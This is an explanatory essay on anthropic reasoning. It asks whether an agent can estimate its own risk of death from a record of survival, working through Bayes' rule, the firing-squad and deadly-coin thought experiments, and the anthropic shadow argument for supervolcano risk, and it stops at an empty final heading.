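# Can an agent learn its own risk of death from experience it only has if it survived?

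## What it means to learn a risk you can only survive

An agent that can die remembers only the dangers it survived, because its memory ends when it dies. This applies to a person, a species, a civilisation or a computer program that learns by trial and error. Philosophers, statisticians and researchers on catastrophic risk disagree about what an agent can learn from such a record. Some think the record makes the world look safer than it is, so estimates of risk need to be corrected upwards. Others think survival is ordinary evidence and needs no special treatment. Whichever view is right, an agent may reason faultlessly from its record and still die before the record is long enough to be useful.

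In the simplest case, one agent faces one danger, which has the same unknown chance of killing it each day. That chance is the agent's *hazard* (the word also covers the chance of dying from a single act). The agent wants to know its hazard, and for now its only evidence is that it has survived n days.

### Bayes' rule and the rule of succession

The standard method for such problems is Bayes' rule. The agent starts with a *prior*, the probability it gives each hypothesis about the hazard before taking the record into account. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is how probable the record would be if that hypothesis were true. The agent multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This gives the *posterior*, the probability the agent should give each hypothesis after seeing the evidence. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Teruji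 Thomas, 2024) explains that learning something shifts probability towards the hypotheses that make it likely, in proportion to how likely they make it.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902) describes an urn that holds two balls, either both white or one white and one black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and gets white both times. If white stands for survival and black for death, the draws describe an agent that has survived two days and whose hazard, or daily chance of death, is either 0 or 1/2. Suppose the two hazards are equally probable at the start. The chance of surviving both days is 1 if the hazard is 0 and 1/4 if it is 1/2. Multiplying each chance by the starting probability of 1/2 gives 1/2 and 1/8, which rescale to 4/5 and 1/5. The agent's chance of dying on the third day is therefore 1/5 × 1/2, or 1/10,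 down from 1/4 on the first day.

How much an agent learns from surviving depends on how much its chance of survival differs between the hypotheses it is considering. In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, the forum writer tobycrisford (2022) imagines Russian roulette with one of two guns picked at random, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, a player who pulls the trigger once and survives should be 99.9% sure of holding the safer gun.

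Laplace then let the hazard take any value between zero and one, with every value equally probable at the start. This is a *uniform prior*. If the hazard is h, the likelihood of n survivals is (1 − h)ⁿ, and the posterior density works out at (n + 1)(1 − h)ⁿ. The average of h under that density is the agent's chance of dying next time:

∫₀¹ h (n + 1)(1 − h)ⁿ dh = 1/(n + 2)

This is the *rule of succession*. It puts the risk of death at 1 in 12 after 10 survivals and at 1 in 1,002 after 1,000. Laplace applied it to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise again.

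The raw frequency of death is the number of deaths in the record divided by the number of days. For a living agent it is zero, however long the record is. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, because a hazard of zero makes an unbroken run of survivals most probable, but it can be badly wrong. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives a probability of about 0.0067 that an event with a true rate of 1 in 200 fails to occur in 1,000 trials. If 10,000 agents faced that hazard every day for 1,000 days, about 67 would still be alive, each with an observed death rate of zero.

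The rule of succession avoids that zero, but its answer depends partly on the uniform prior, and other priors give very different answers. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes how Haldane, a British scientist, proposed in 1932 to reserve a share of the prior for a hazard of exactly zero. If that share is half and the other half is spread evenly, the chance of dying next time falls to 1/(n + 2)². Another prior, proposed by the statistician Harold Jeffreys, puts extra weight on hazards near zero and near one.

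| Method | Chance of dying next time | After 10 survivals | After 1,000 survivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw frequency | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Laplace's uniform prior | 1/(n + 2) | 1 in 12 | 1 in 1,002 |
| Jeffreys' prior | 1/(2n + 2) | 1 in 22 | 1 in 2,002 |
| Haldane's prior | 1/(n + 2)² | 1 in 144 | 1 in 1,004,004 |

Two agents with the same record of a thousand survivals can thus differ by a factor of a thousand in their estimates of the chance of dying tomorrow, and nothing in that record can show which is right. There is no special reason to prefer the uniform prior, which puts the chance of dying on the first day at one half, an absurd figure for most dangers.

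The gap widens further over long periods. Under the uniform prior, an agent with n survivals has a chance of (n + 1)/(n + z + 1) of surviving the next z trials, so after a hundred safe days it has a 1/2 chance of surviving another 101. Haldane's prior gives a much higher chance. In an example from Wagenmakers and colleagues, with 10 past successes and 11 to come, the uniform prior yields 1/2 and Haldane's yields 23/24.

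Survival also cannot help an agent choose between two hypotheses that both made it certain. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) revives this objection from Karl Popper. When two hypotheses both make the evidence certain, Bayes' rule raises the probability of each but leaves their ratio unchanged. For example, "this danger does not exist" and "this danger starts tomorrow" both make n survivals up to today certain. An agent that began by thinking one ten times as probable as the other will still think so even if it has survived a million days. The calculations above avoid this problem only because they assume that the hazard is the same every day.

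A learner that survives its failures can correct its estimate of the risk. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) shows that, under the uniform prior, the chance of failure on the next trial after one failure in n trials is 2/(n + 2), twice the chance after n trials with no failures. Our agent never makes that correction, because its first failure kills it. Its estimate falls every day it survives, so it is lowest on the day the agent dies.

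### Data that only survivors can have

If someone catches a hundred fish in a pond and all are longer than six inches, that is poor evidence about smaller fish when the net has six-inch holes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opens *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* with this example, which goes back to the astronomer Arthur Eddington, and then applies the idea to observers. Someone has to exist in a suitable place to have any data, and the limit this puts on what they can observe is called an *observation selection effect*. For the daily hazard the limit is total, because an agent that checks its own record on day n will find n survivals whatever the hazard was.

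*Survivorship bias* is the error of treating cases picked because they survived as typical of all cases. Thomas gives the example of a man who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He has learned little or nothing about the diet, because he would have found ten centenarians even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random, and all ten had reached 100, he would have had good evidence about it. The data look the same in both studies, and much of the disagreement about an agent's own past is about which study that past resembles more.

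### Three meanings of "systematically underestimates"

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) claimed that people who rely on observed frequencies systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that destroy observers. "Systematically underestimate" can mean at least three things.

One problem with learning a risk you can only survive can be that the raw frequency of death in the agent's experience is too low. This is true of any agent with a hazard above zero and a clean record, and it has more to do with having observed zero events than with the event being death. Thomas compares a coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row. The observed frequency of heads is 0, but the true chance is probably a little higher, even though no one's survival is involved. An agent can deal with the problem by not using the raw frequency as its estimate.

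Survivors of a dangerous process can also come to believe it is safer than it is. Suppose that 1,000 agents face a fixed daily hazard of 1/10 and all estimate it using the rule of succession. At first the survivors overestimate the hazard, putting it at 1/5 after three days. After eight days their estimate is correct, and from then on they underestimate it. On day 30, the 42 or so who remain all put the hazard at 1/32, less than a third of its true value.

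Non-Bayesian methods do not avoid this problem. Suppose an agent concludes that its hazard is below 1% per trial once it has survived 299 trials in a row. If its hazard is exactly 1%, it has only a 5% chance of surviving that long, and 5% is a conventional error rate. But 95% of agents with that hazard die before concluding anything, and every one that survives to apply the rule is wrong. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) makes the general point that frequentist methods judge a procedure by how it performs at a fixed true value, so if selection changes which data appear, the reported accuracy must change too.

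The remaining meaning is that beliefs are wrong on average over all the cases the prior allows. Some agents now face a 9 in 10 risk of death each day and others 1 in 10,000, in the proportions the prior gives those values. The question is whether the agents' beliefs are *calibrated*, meaning that things they call 10% probable happen 10% of the time. *Bayesian Classification and Regression with High Dimensional Features* (2007) proves that Bayesian beliefs are calibrated on average if the hazards follow the prior and the model of how the data arise is correct.

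Selection need not bias a Bayesian estimate if the prior is correct. The statistician Andrew Gelman tested a similar case by simulation in *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016). He generated a million true effects, added noise of the same typical size, and looked only at the results large enough for a researcher to announce with confidence. Among those, the conventional estimates averaged 2.64, while the true effects averaged 1.34. With the correct prior, the Bayesian estimates averaged 1.68 and the corresponding true effects 1.69, so even severe selection caused no visible bias. The guarantee fails when the prior does not match the real spread of cases, and Gelman singles out flat priors, the kind behind the rule of succession, as a regular source of bad inferences. An agent that has only its own record has little to check its prior against.

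It also matters whether each case has its own true value or all cases share one. Yekutieli's *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) discusses this using an example from the statisticians Mandel and Rinott, in which we see an experiment only if it produces at least two successes. Selection doesn't change the Bayesian answer when each experiment has its own chance of success, drawn fresh from the prior, but it does when all the experiments share one unknown chance. Similarly, if agents each have their own hazard, low hazards are over-represented among the living, so being alive is informative. If a great many agents share one hazard, someone was likely to survive whatever its level, so learning only that a survivor exists is much less informative.

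So one of the three claims can be true while another is false. Survivors of a hazard of 1/10 may all be wrong about it even though survivors across the whole range of hazards are right on average. *Against Anthropic Shadow* accepts that, at a fixed true rate, surviving observers will on average find too few catastrophes in their past. But it denies that any of them should raise their estimate of the rate for that reason, because no observer knows the true rate and a low rate would also produce a clean record.

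### What else the agent can know

Few real agents have only their own survival to go on, and other evidence often matters more.

An agent with neighbours can learn about its own risk of death by counting those who go missing, as long as it has reason to think their hazard resembles its own. Bostrom's *Primer* quotes Francis Bacon's story of a man in a temple who was shown a picture of people who had made vows to the gods and then escaped shipwreck. He asked where the painter had put those who drowned after their vows. Bostrom remarks that nobody at the time could see the bottom of the sea. People ashore could still have noticed that the sailors were missing. The astronomer Milan Ćirković applies the same method to planets. In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), he argues that Earth's own record is a poor guide to how often catastrophes strike planets, and he looks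 to other planetary systems instead. The nearby star Tau Ceti may have around ten times as much cometary and asteroidal material as the solar system, and he conjectures that any Earth-like planet there suffers far heavier bombardment.

An agent can also learn from injuries and *near misses*, events that could have destroyed it but did not. A danger that kills only some of the time leaves traces in a survivor's record, so the agent can estimate its risk of death by multiplying how often the danger strikes by the chance that a strike is fatal. Dynomight (2024) estimates the risk of nuclear war this way in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, starting from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The weak point is the chance that a strike is fatal. The agent can count its near misses, but it has never seen one end in its own death, so it has to get that number from somewhere else.

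Often it comes from knowledge of the mechanism. Laplace added to his sunrise bet that the odds are "incomparably greater" for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan, whom Wagenmakers and colleagues quote, called all the probabilities that the rule of succession gives for a pattern continuing "merely minima, which may be augmented by other sources of knowledge." Knowing the mechanism does raise the probability for sunrises, but it can lower it for other patterns. Dynomight imagines juggling chainsaws every weekend for a few months without an accident and announcing that it is perfectly safe. What anyone knows about chainsaws easily outweighs a few months of luck. Even a juggler who knew nothing about chainsaws, and had only the rule of succession and a dozen safe weekends, would have to put the chance of dying on the next one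 at 1 in 14.

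## Surviving a firing squad and a deadly coin

The philosopher John Leslie, in *World ensemble, or design*, the opening chapter of *Universes* (1989), imagines a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all fifty sharpshooters miss. The prisoner begins to ask why, then reflects that he could not ask if he were dead, so survival was the only outcome he could have observed. Leslie thought this reflection inadequate and said the prisoner ought to conclude, "I'm popular with the sharpshooters".

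Bayes' rule strongly supports Leslie. Suppose the marksmen either agreed to miss or tried to hit, and that half of their aimed shots miss. The chance that fifty aimed shots all miss is then 1 in 2⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁵. If they agreed to miss, the chance is close to 1. A prisoner who gave such an agreement a one-in-a-million chance beforehand should, after surviving, think it about a billion times as probable as bad aim. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to deny that the prisoner may apply Bayes' rule here in the ordinary way.

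### Sober's objection and the step that fails

Leslie told the story to make a point about physics. The constants of nature seem to lie in a narrow range that permits life, and some people take this as evidence that somebody designed the universe. A common reply is that nobody could have observed constants that rule out observers. Leslie meant the firing squad as a counterexample to that reply. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, defended the reply in *The Design Argument* (2004) and accepted that the same selection effect applies to the prisoner.

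The defence rests on a rule about evidence, which Kotzen sets out in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* (2012). Let E be the evidence, let I be the information about how the observer came by it, and let D and C be two hypotheses. The rule is that E favours D over C only if

P(E | D and I) > P(E | C and I)

where P(E | D and I) is the probability of E if D and I are both true. The rule gives the right answer for Eddington's fishing net: the catch will be a large fish whatever the pond contains, so both probabilities are 1 and the catch favours neither hypothesis.

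Now let D be "the marksmen meant to miss", C be "the marksmen tried to hit", E be "I observe that I am alive", and I be "I am here to observe something". Anyone who is here to observe something will find that they are alive, so given I, the probability of E is again 1 under both D and C. By this rule, the prisoner's survival is no evidence about whether the marksmen meant to miss.

Weisberg answered in *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) that a rule with this result rejects plainly correct inferences, and that Sober had included the wrong things in the background information. According to Kotzen, Weisberg would allow only conditional statements about what the observer could not have observed. For the prisoner, that means "if they had hit me, I would not have observed it". The prisoner knew this before anyone fired, and it doesn't imply that he would survive. With only that as background,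 the chance of observing survival is close to 1 if the marksmen meant to miss and about 1 in 10¹⁵ if they did not.

So "I could not have observed my death" does not imply "I was certain to observe my survival". If the prisoner observed anything, he was certain to observe that he had survived. But whether he would observe anything depended on the marksmen, and he is trying to learn about them.

Kotzen agrees with Weisberg about the prisoner but thinks the rule itself is flawed. If the background must include everything about how the observation came about, it will include the fact that the process ended in this observation. Every piece of evidence then has probability 1 under every hypothesis, so no evidence can favor one hypothesis over another. Weisberg and Sober each need a principled limit on what the background includes. Kotzen avoids the problem by treating I as one more piece of evidence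 and comparing P(E and I | D) with P(E and I | C).

In the fishing case this changes nothing, because the size of the holes doesn't depend on which fish live in the pond. Kotzen then adds a research assistant who knows the pond and always brings the net most likely to catch the majority kind of fish. If the assistant brings a net with large holes, that alone is evidence that most of the fish are large, even though the catch adds no further evidence. Like the assistant's choice of net, the prisoner's survival limits what he can observe and also depends on which hypothesis is true.

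Sober's rule also leads to an odd disagreement. Suppose a bystander watches the execution and talks to the prisoner afterwards. They agree about the marksmen's skill, the number of shots and the result. Under the rule, the bystander may conclude that the marksmen meant to miss, because the bystander could have seen the prisoner die. The prisoner may not draw that conclusion, and nothing they tell each other can resolve the disagreement. Kotzen counts this against the rule, and it is hard to see what would justify accepting it.

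In a 2009 paper, Sober writes that the fine-tuning argument assumes that the constants never change. He concedes that if they could flip between right and wrong values from moment to moment, a designer would arguably make our observations more likely than chance would. Someone alive in such a universe at noon could have been dead by one o'clock, which is exactly the prisoner's position. Kotzen doubts that time makes the difference. He imagines learning that, soon after his conception, doctors either stored the fertilised egg carefully or threw it around the laboratory. His existence today seems to favour careful storage, even though he was not around beforehand to wonder about it. This dispute matters for the origin of the universe, but the case of an agent trying to learn its own hazard is less contested because the agent was alive when the danger began.

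Leslie added that the prisoner need not suspect a plot if "immensely many firing squads are at work" and he is one of the rare survivors. But other squads don't affect the aim of the fifty people facing this prisoner. Leslie would agree, since he says the same of other universes. Even if the prisoner already knew that 10¹⁵ squads were at work, the odds of a plot rather than luck in his own case would still be a billion to one. The exception fits someone who reads in a newspaper that a prisoner somewhere has survived, because with that many squads somebody probably would.

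### The deadly coin

Few real dangers resemble fifty rifles firing at once. The writer Christopher King devised a case in which an agent survives a modest risk several times and has to estimate its chance of dying the next time. A coin has a zero on one side and a one on the other. Either it always lands on zero or it is fair, and the player gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. The player flips the coin repeatedly and dies the first time it lands on one.

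As in Laplace's urn, the hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 1/2, so the chance of a one on the first flip is 1/4. A fair coin has only a 1 in 128 chance of producing seven zeros, so after seven zeros the probability that the coin is fair falls from 1/2 to 1/129. The chance that the next flip kills is half that, or 1/258.

King contrasts this with the view that the player should still say 1/4. On that view, a player who looks back can only ever find zeros, so the zeros carry no information. This is Sober's treatment of the prisoner applied to a run of flips. It also resembles the strongest remark that Thomas quotes from Ćirković and colleagues, that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to extinguish humanity. (They did not discuss coins, and having no confidence in an estimate is vaguer than sticking to 1/4.)

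Counting players is the easiest way to see which number is right. Suppose a million people play, half with each kind of coin.

| | Safe coin | Fair coin | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Players at the start | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Alive after seven flips | 500,000 | 3,906 | 503,906 |
| Chance of death each survivor states | 1/258 | 1/258 | 1/258 |
| Expected deaths on the eighth flip | 0 | 1,953 | 1,953 |
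| True chance of death | 0 | 1/2 | 1/258 |

The 3,906 survivors with fair coins all badly underestimate their risk of dying on the next flip, which they put at 1 in 258 when it is 1 in 2. The other survivors, more than 99% of the total, hold safe coins and slightly overestimate a risk of zero. These errors balance because the few underestimates are so large. As a group the survivors are calibrated, since about 1 in 258 of them will die on the next flip. The game contradicts a commenter on King's argument, who maintained that anyone who survives long enough is probably underestimating the background risk.

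The survivors would be calibrated at 1/4 only if new players replaced the dead after every round until half the players again held fair coins. In a forum discussion of Thomas's paper, a commenter called trammell looked for a rule of reasoning that would make survival uninformative. Such a rule would have to pick a moment in time, then pick among the worlds in which someone is alive at that moment, while leaving the prior between dangerous and safe worlds unchanged. Applied to the coin, the rule amounts to replacing the dead in this way. Trammell did not think anyone endorses it.

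A more ordinary way to get 1/4 is to change the game. Dynomight describes two dinners at which each guest must fire a revolver at their own head and may then bet on a second shot, winning $40 if it is harmless and losing $60 if not. At one dinner, each revolver is either fully loaded or empty, so a guest who survives knows the gun is empty and should take the bet. At the other, everyone knows that every revolver has bullets in half its chambers. Surviving the first shot is no evidence about the second, so the bet is bad. Similarly, if someone secretly picked a new coin before each flip, with even odds of safe or fair, the chance of a one would be 1/4 every time, even after seven zeros. The difference between the games does not depend on death, since, as Dynomight points out, the guests could fire into the ground and go home if the gun went off without changing any of the answers.

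This calibration depends on a correct prior. Suppose the million players still think that half the coins are safe when 99% are fair. About 7,734 people with fair coins and 10,000 with safe ones then survive seven flips. They all put their risk of dying on the next flip at 1 in 258, but more than one in five of them die on it.

### Paying for accurate forecasts

King also argues that a player who says 1/4 does worse by the player's own standards. Before each flip the player states a probability p that the coin will show a one. The player then earns

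1,000 × (1 − (p − x)²)

units of something worth having, where x is 1 if the coin shows a one and 0 if it does not. This is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that people who want the highest expected payment should state the probability they actually believe. Someone who thinks the chance of a one is q expects to earn most by saying p = q. The payment takes the form of cookies for the player's friend Timmy, so it is worth the same to the player whether or not the player lives.

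Now imagine the player deciding, before the first flip, what to say in every situation that could come up. One of those situations is being alive after seven zeros. The player reaches it with a safe coin with probability 1/2 and with a fair coin with probability 1/2 × 1/128, or 1/256. The expected payment from that one forecast is

1,000 × [½(1 − p²) + (1/256)(1 − ½p² − ½(1 − p)²)]

which is highest at p = 1/258. That is the figure from Bayes' rule, and the calculation reached it without asking what a survivor may infer from surviving. A player who plans to say 1/4 gives up about 30 units in expectation on this forecast. The figure is an average that includes the players who die earlier and never make the forecast. For a player who does get there, the expected loss is about 61 units.

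Timmy matters more to the argument than he seems to. If the player were paid only after surviving the flip, the best forecast would be zero, because every payment would follow a flip that showed a zero. The player could always safely ignore the outcomes in which the forecast was wrong and they died. King's argument therefore applies to agents who care about what happens after they die, which includes most people, though not for every decision.

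Accurate risk estimates help even a player who wants to live and doesn't care about being calibrated. Suppose that after seven zeros each survivor can either flip again or accept a fixed 10% chance of death. If the survivors refuse to learn from having survived, they will still put the risk of flipping at 1/4 and take the 10%, and about 50,391 of the 503,906 will die. That is about 26 times the roughly 1,953 who would die if they all flipped.

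### Does death need a rule of its own?

The scoring argument covers one game. In a more general argument, King imagines that an agent never quite ceases to exist. Whenever it would have died, it becomes a ghost that can only do nothing from then on. King calls this "anthropic undeath". The ghost changes nothing in the world, and the agent values every outcome as it did before, including the loss of its life. Any plan therefore has the same consequences and the same value with ghosts as without them, so the best plan must also be the same.

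In the ghost version, though, no outcome removes the agent, so there is no selection effect for a special rule to correct. The best plan uses Bayes' rule in the ordinary way. This is also the best plan in the mortal version, so a mortal agent following it uses Bayes' rule in the ordinary way too.

One commenter objected that the ghost might have experiences. An agent that expects heaven after death will choose differently from one that expects hell, so adding a ghost could change what the agent wants to do. King replied that undeath begins, by definition, only after all experience has ended, so if there is an afterlife, the ghost appears only once that is over. The reply works because the ghost is a bookkeeping device. But the argument still depends on the agent having settled preferences about outcomes in which it is dead, and having existed in time to plan before the danger began. King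 admits to being puzzled by cases in which the agent did not exist beforehand, and Kotzen's fertilised egg is difficult for the same reason.

The same commenter then proposed a game of Russian roulette with two rounds and one bullet, in which the player doesn't know how many chambers the gun has. Surviving both rounds earns the biggest prize, and the player may stop early for a smaller one. The commenter argued that the player can't learn anything useful from surviving the first round, because a player who has any use for the information must have survived. King answered that the player at least learns that the gun has more than one chamber. The commenter conceded only that, but the concession defeats the argument, because ruling out one chamber is just the extreme case of an update that also applies to higher numbers of chambers. A player survives the first round half the time with a two-chambered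 gun and five times in six with a six-chambered one. If the two guns were equally probable at first, survival raises the probability of the six-chambered gun to 5/8.

A better objection uses two coins, each either safe or fair, and the player dies only if both show a one in the same round. Suppose the player survives a long run in which each coin has shown a one, but never in the same round. Both coins must then be fair, so the chance of dying in the next round is 1/4, however long the run has been. A long record of survival is therefore compatible with a high risk of death. King accepted this calculation but denied that it had anything to do with death. If two ones opened a box with a diamond in it, a player who had never found the diamond would reason in the same way and also get 1/4.

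The discussion ended with a version in which the player can see only one of the two coins. The player learns about the hidden coin only by surviving rounds in which the visible coin shows a one, because the hidden coin must then have shown a zero. After three such rounds, the probability that the hidden coin is fair has fallen from 1/2 to 1/9. When the visible coin shows a zero, the player would have survived anyway and learns nothing about the hidden coin. The commenter concluded that the player gets no information about the hidden coin and so should not change its probability, which is right only for those rounds.

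Another commenter imagined spending an hour in a box with a radioactive nucleus that has a half-life of one minute and kills the occupant when it decays. The chance of surviving is 1 in 2⁶⁰, about one in a billion billion, but the commenter would still be sure of quantum mechanics after coming out alive. King replied with the bystander's argument again: physicists waiting outside would see the same thing and could not accept both the theory and the description of the experiment, and the survivor has no grounds for disagreeing with them. The commenter also mentioned a more mundane explanation, that somebody forgot to put the nucleus in. Even a tiny prior probability of that would far outweigh the alternative.

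King thinks that a sufficiently improbable run of escapes would be evidence for a hidden protective mechanism, which he calls an "anthropic angel". Each further escape would be a reason to trust the angel more, so the agent should become less afraid over time. That follows only if the angel stays as dependable as it has been. Popper's objection applies here too, because past escapes are equally consistent with an angel that is about to stop protecting the agent.

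### Howard's ball-drawing game

In the 2024 forum discussion of Thomas's paper, Will Howard accepted that survival might be ordinary evidence but argued that an agent who acts on it will predictably choose badly. In his example, a game master draws balls from a jar and puts each one back. Jack loses at once if a ball is red. After an unknown number of rounds, the game master stops and offers Jack a choice between one more draw and a fixed 10% chance of losing. Jill gets the same offer, but her earlier rounds are only practice, so she sees red balls and keeps playing. Both start out thinking that 15% of the balls are red, but 20% are.

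After enough practice, Jill will see that about one ball in five is red and will usually take the fixed 10%. Jack reaches the choice only if every ball so far was green. If he updates on a long green run, he will decide that red balls are very rare and ask for another draw. He will do this whatever is in the jar, so his record seems useless as a guide. Howard concluded that Jack would do better to stick to his prior, and supported this with the example of a coin that has landed heads thirty times in a row. If tails meant extinction, flipping it again would still seem stupid.

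Lukas Finnveden asked which part of the ordinary account Howard was rejecting. Howard's objection implied that Jack and Jill, after seeing the same run of green balls, either have different beliefs about the jar or should choose differently despite having the same beliefs and preferences, and neither option is attractive. Howard wrote a script to simulate the game and withdrew the objection the day after posting it. He had missed that more players survive from jars with few red balls, and that Bayes' rule accounts for this exactly. In the simulation, Jack's best strategy was to update on the green run.

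Counting survivors gives the same result. Many mixtures of jars average 15% red, so suppose that half the jars are 5% red and half are 25% red. If a million Jacks play ten rounds each, about 299,369 of those with the better jar survive, and about 28,157 of those with the worse one. If all the survivors draw again, about 22,008 lose. If they all stick to the prior of 15% and take the fixed 10% risk instead, about 32,753 lose. Jack should therefore draw again after ten green balls, because his survival makes it more likely that he has the better jar.

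Howard's original example went wrong by judging Jack's strategy only for a jar in which 20% of the balls are red. With that jar, every surviving Jack who asks for another draw is making a mistake. But Jack doesn't know which jar he has, and a strategy that is bad for jars with many red balls can still be the best one for him. If he were certain from the start that exactly 15% of the balls were red, no run of green would change his mind, and he would be right to take the 10% risk instead. The coin that lands heads thirty times is close to that case, because people find it very hard to believe that anyone could weight a coin so heavily, so they keep treating it as fair. But they would need to be extremely sure, since a fair coin does this only about once in a billion tries.

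Howard noted that he had tried various settings but had not proved that there is no counterexample. There is a short proof for games of this kind. A strategy specifies what to do after each possible record, and its total expected loss is the sum of the losses after each record. Choosing the best option for each record separately therefore minimizes the total. Jack has only one record to plan for, an unbroken run of green, and he can find the best option after it by applying Bayes' rule to a correct prior. The game master must also stop for reasons unconnected with the jar, or the offer itself would be evidence. Dynomight makes the same point with bags of marbles. If a red marble means that you go home, or die, before anyone offers you a bet, that doesn't affect how you should bet after a blue one.

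Drawing again is still the worse choice for the Jacks with the worse jar. About 7,039 of these 28,157 lose, compared with 2,816 if they had taken the fixed risk. No rule based on their own record could have spared them without causing more deaths among the other Jacks than it prevented, because ten green balls from a bad jar look exactly like ten from a good one.

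## Estimating supervolcano risk from Earth's own record

Howard's Jack could only ever have drawn green balls, but Earth's record includes disasters that life survived. The Toba volcano in Sumatra erupted about 74,000 years ago, and according to one speculative hypothesis, only about a thousand people survived. Geologists can estimate the risk of eruptions that size by dividing the number they find by the time the record covers. Ćirković and colleagues argued in 2010 that this estimate is too low, because nobody would be left to count an eruption that killed everyone. They used the term *anthropic shadow* for the region of past events that observers cannot find in their own record.

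### Where the factor of 5.5 comes from

Their basic model covers a single stretch of time, such as a million years. A supervolcano erupts during it with probability P, and if it does, humanity survives with probability Q. Take P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, and imagine 200 planets like Earth. On 100 of them nothing happens. The other 100 have an eruption, and people survive on 10. That leaves 110 planets with people, and 10 of those, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. In symbols:

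P(eruption | survival) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The true chance of an eruption, 1/2, is 5.5 times as large as 1/11. Ćirković had already defined this ratio in 2007, using the same numbers, as the "anthropic overconfidence parameter":

η = P / P(eruption | survival) = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

With Q = 0.1, the ratio is about 1.9 when P is 0.9 and about 9.9 when P is 0.01, so it is largest for rare events. It also grows without limit as Q approaches zero.

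In his 2007 paper, Ćirković used the ratio to argue against the "rare Earth" hypothesis, which holds that intelligent life is very uncommon. Some of its supporters argue that Earth's catastrophes were, improbably, severe enough to clear the way for new species but too mild to end life. The object that struck 65 million years ago was 10 to 20 kilometres across, and a much larger or smaller one would probably have led to a world without humans. Ćirković replied that observers anywhere will find a history that allowed them to exist, so finding one on Earth is poor evidence about other planets.

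Ćirković and colleagues used the same calculation to warn that we may underestimate risk. In their example, "the actual probability of such an event is 5.5 times our initial estimate". They thought the correction mattered for any poorly understood hazard that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors and that people estimate mainly from Earth's own record. Their list includes asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby supernovae and giant solar flares. Evidence from beyond Earth reduces the problem. For instance, astronomers can count supernovae in other galaxies. The Moon preserves craters much better than Earth does, but nobody can yet date enough of them, and most of the large ones come from an unusual bombardment about four billion years ago.

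They also plotted Earth's known craters by size and age and pointed to the lack of large recent ones. If a 100-kilometre object had hit Earth in the last million years, nobody would be here to find the crater, so they argued that the absence of such a crater does not show that these impacts are very improbable. The argument is fair, but the plot is weak evidence for the shadow itself, because very large impacts are so rare that a few million years without one would be normal anyway.

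The arithmetic behind 5.5 is correct, but it solves a different problem from the geologist's. The figure of 1/11 is the probability that there was an eruption in the last period, given that P is 1/2 and humanity survived. Someone who already knows both facts should think an eruption in the last period much less probable than one in the next, which is a real asymmetry between past and future. The geologist instead knows how many eruptions there were and wants to find P.

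### From a coin to a volcano

Thomas imagines an Earth with one inhabitant in each generation until life ends. Before each generation, an eruption occurs with probability P, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack is the nth inhabitant, where n is large. He knows that Q = q, and he can see from the rocks that eruptions preceded a fraction f of the generations and that none ended life. Thomas holds that Jack should become confident that P is close to f.

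Eddington's fishing net seems to count against this. Jack could not have found a fatal eruption in his past, just as the net could not have caught a small fish, so finding none seems equally uninformative. Thomas replies, much as Kotzen does with the assistant's choice of net, that the holes themselves can be evidence. If somebody designed the net to catch every fish in this pond, big holes strongly suggest that the pond has no small fish.

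Jack knows that he is the nth Earthling and that no eruption before him was fatal. Given the first fact, the second adds no evidence about P. But life is more likely to last n generations if eruptions are rare, so the existence of an nth Earthling is evidence for a low P. In this respect Jack is like the centenarians the researcher picked when they were young. Their age was good evidence about their diet.

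Neither analogy matches Jack's situation exactly, so Thomas gets there from an ordinary coin by changing one thing at a time. Jacob flips a coin n times to find its chance of heads. If the chance is p, the probability of a particular sequence with a fraction f of heads is

p^(fn) × (1 − p)^(n − fn)

which is highest when p = f. The peak gets sharper as n increases. If 40% of the flips are heads, the evidence favours a chance of 0.4 over 0.5 by only 1.5 to 1 after 20 flips, but by about 3,100 to 1 after 400.

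Jacob's dog, Gemma, is also watching the coin. She barks with probability 1 − q each time it lands heads and stays quiet when it lands tails. She never barks. If Jacob had not been watching, her silence would be some evidence that there were few heads. But he has counted fn heads, and with that many the chance of silence is q^(fn) whatever the coin's bias, so he learns nothing more about the bias from her silence.

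In the next case, a parallel series of generations lives on Mars with no risk of extinction. Jill, the nth Martian, studies Earth. For her, an eruption corresponds to heads and a fatal eruption to a bark. She could have seen life on Earth end, and she knows that it didn't. By Jacob's reasoning, she should conclude that P is close to f. Unlike Gemma's barking, eruptions affect how many people ever exist. Thomas thinks this difference doesn't matter, though this is the most controversial step.

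The remaining step is from Jill's beliefs to Jack's. Suppose they share all the knowledge they can, including q, the full history of eruptions, and the fact that both of them exist. The main knowledge they can't share is his "I am Jack" and her "I am Jill". Whatever the value of P, the shared facts leave open exactly these two possibilities. If the two are equally probable for every value of P, learning which is true can't favour one value over another, so Jack should believe what Jill believes about eruptions.

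Thomas argues that Jack, like Jill, did not know before looking whether there had been a fatal eruption. Jack infers that there was none from the fact that he lives on Earth in the nth generation, which he had to learn like anyone else. Before he learned it, he might have been Jill for all he knew.

### Two effects that cancel

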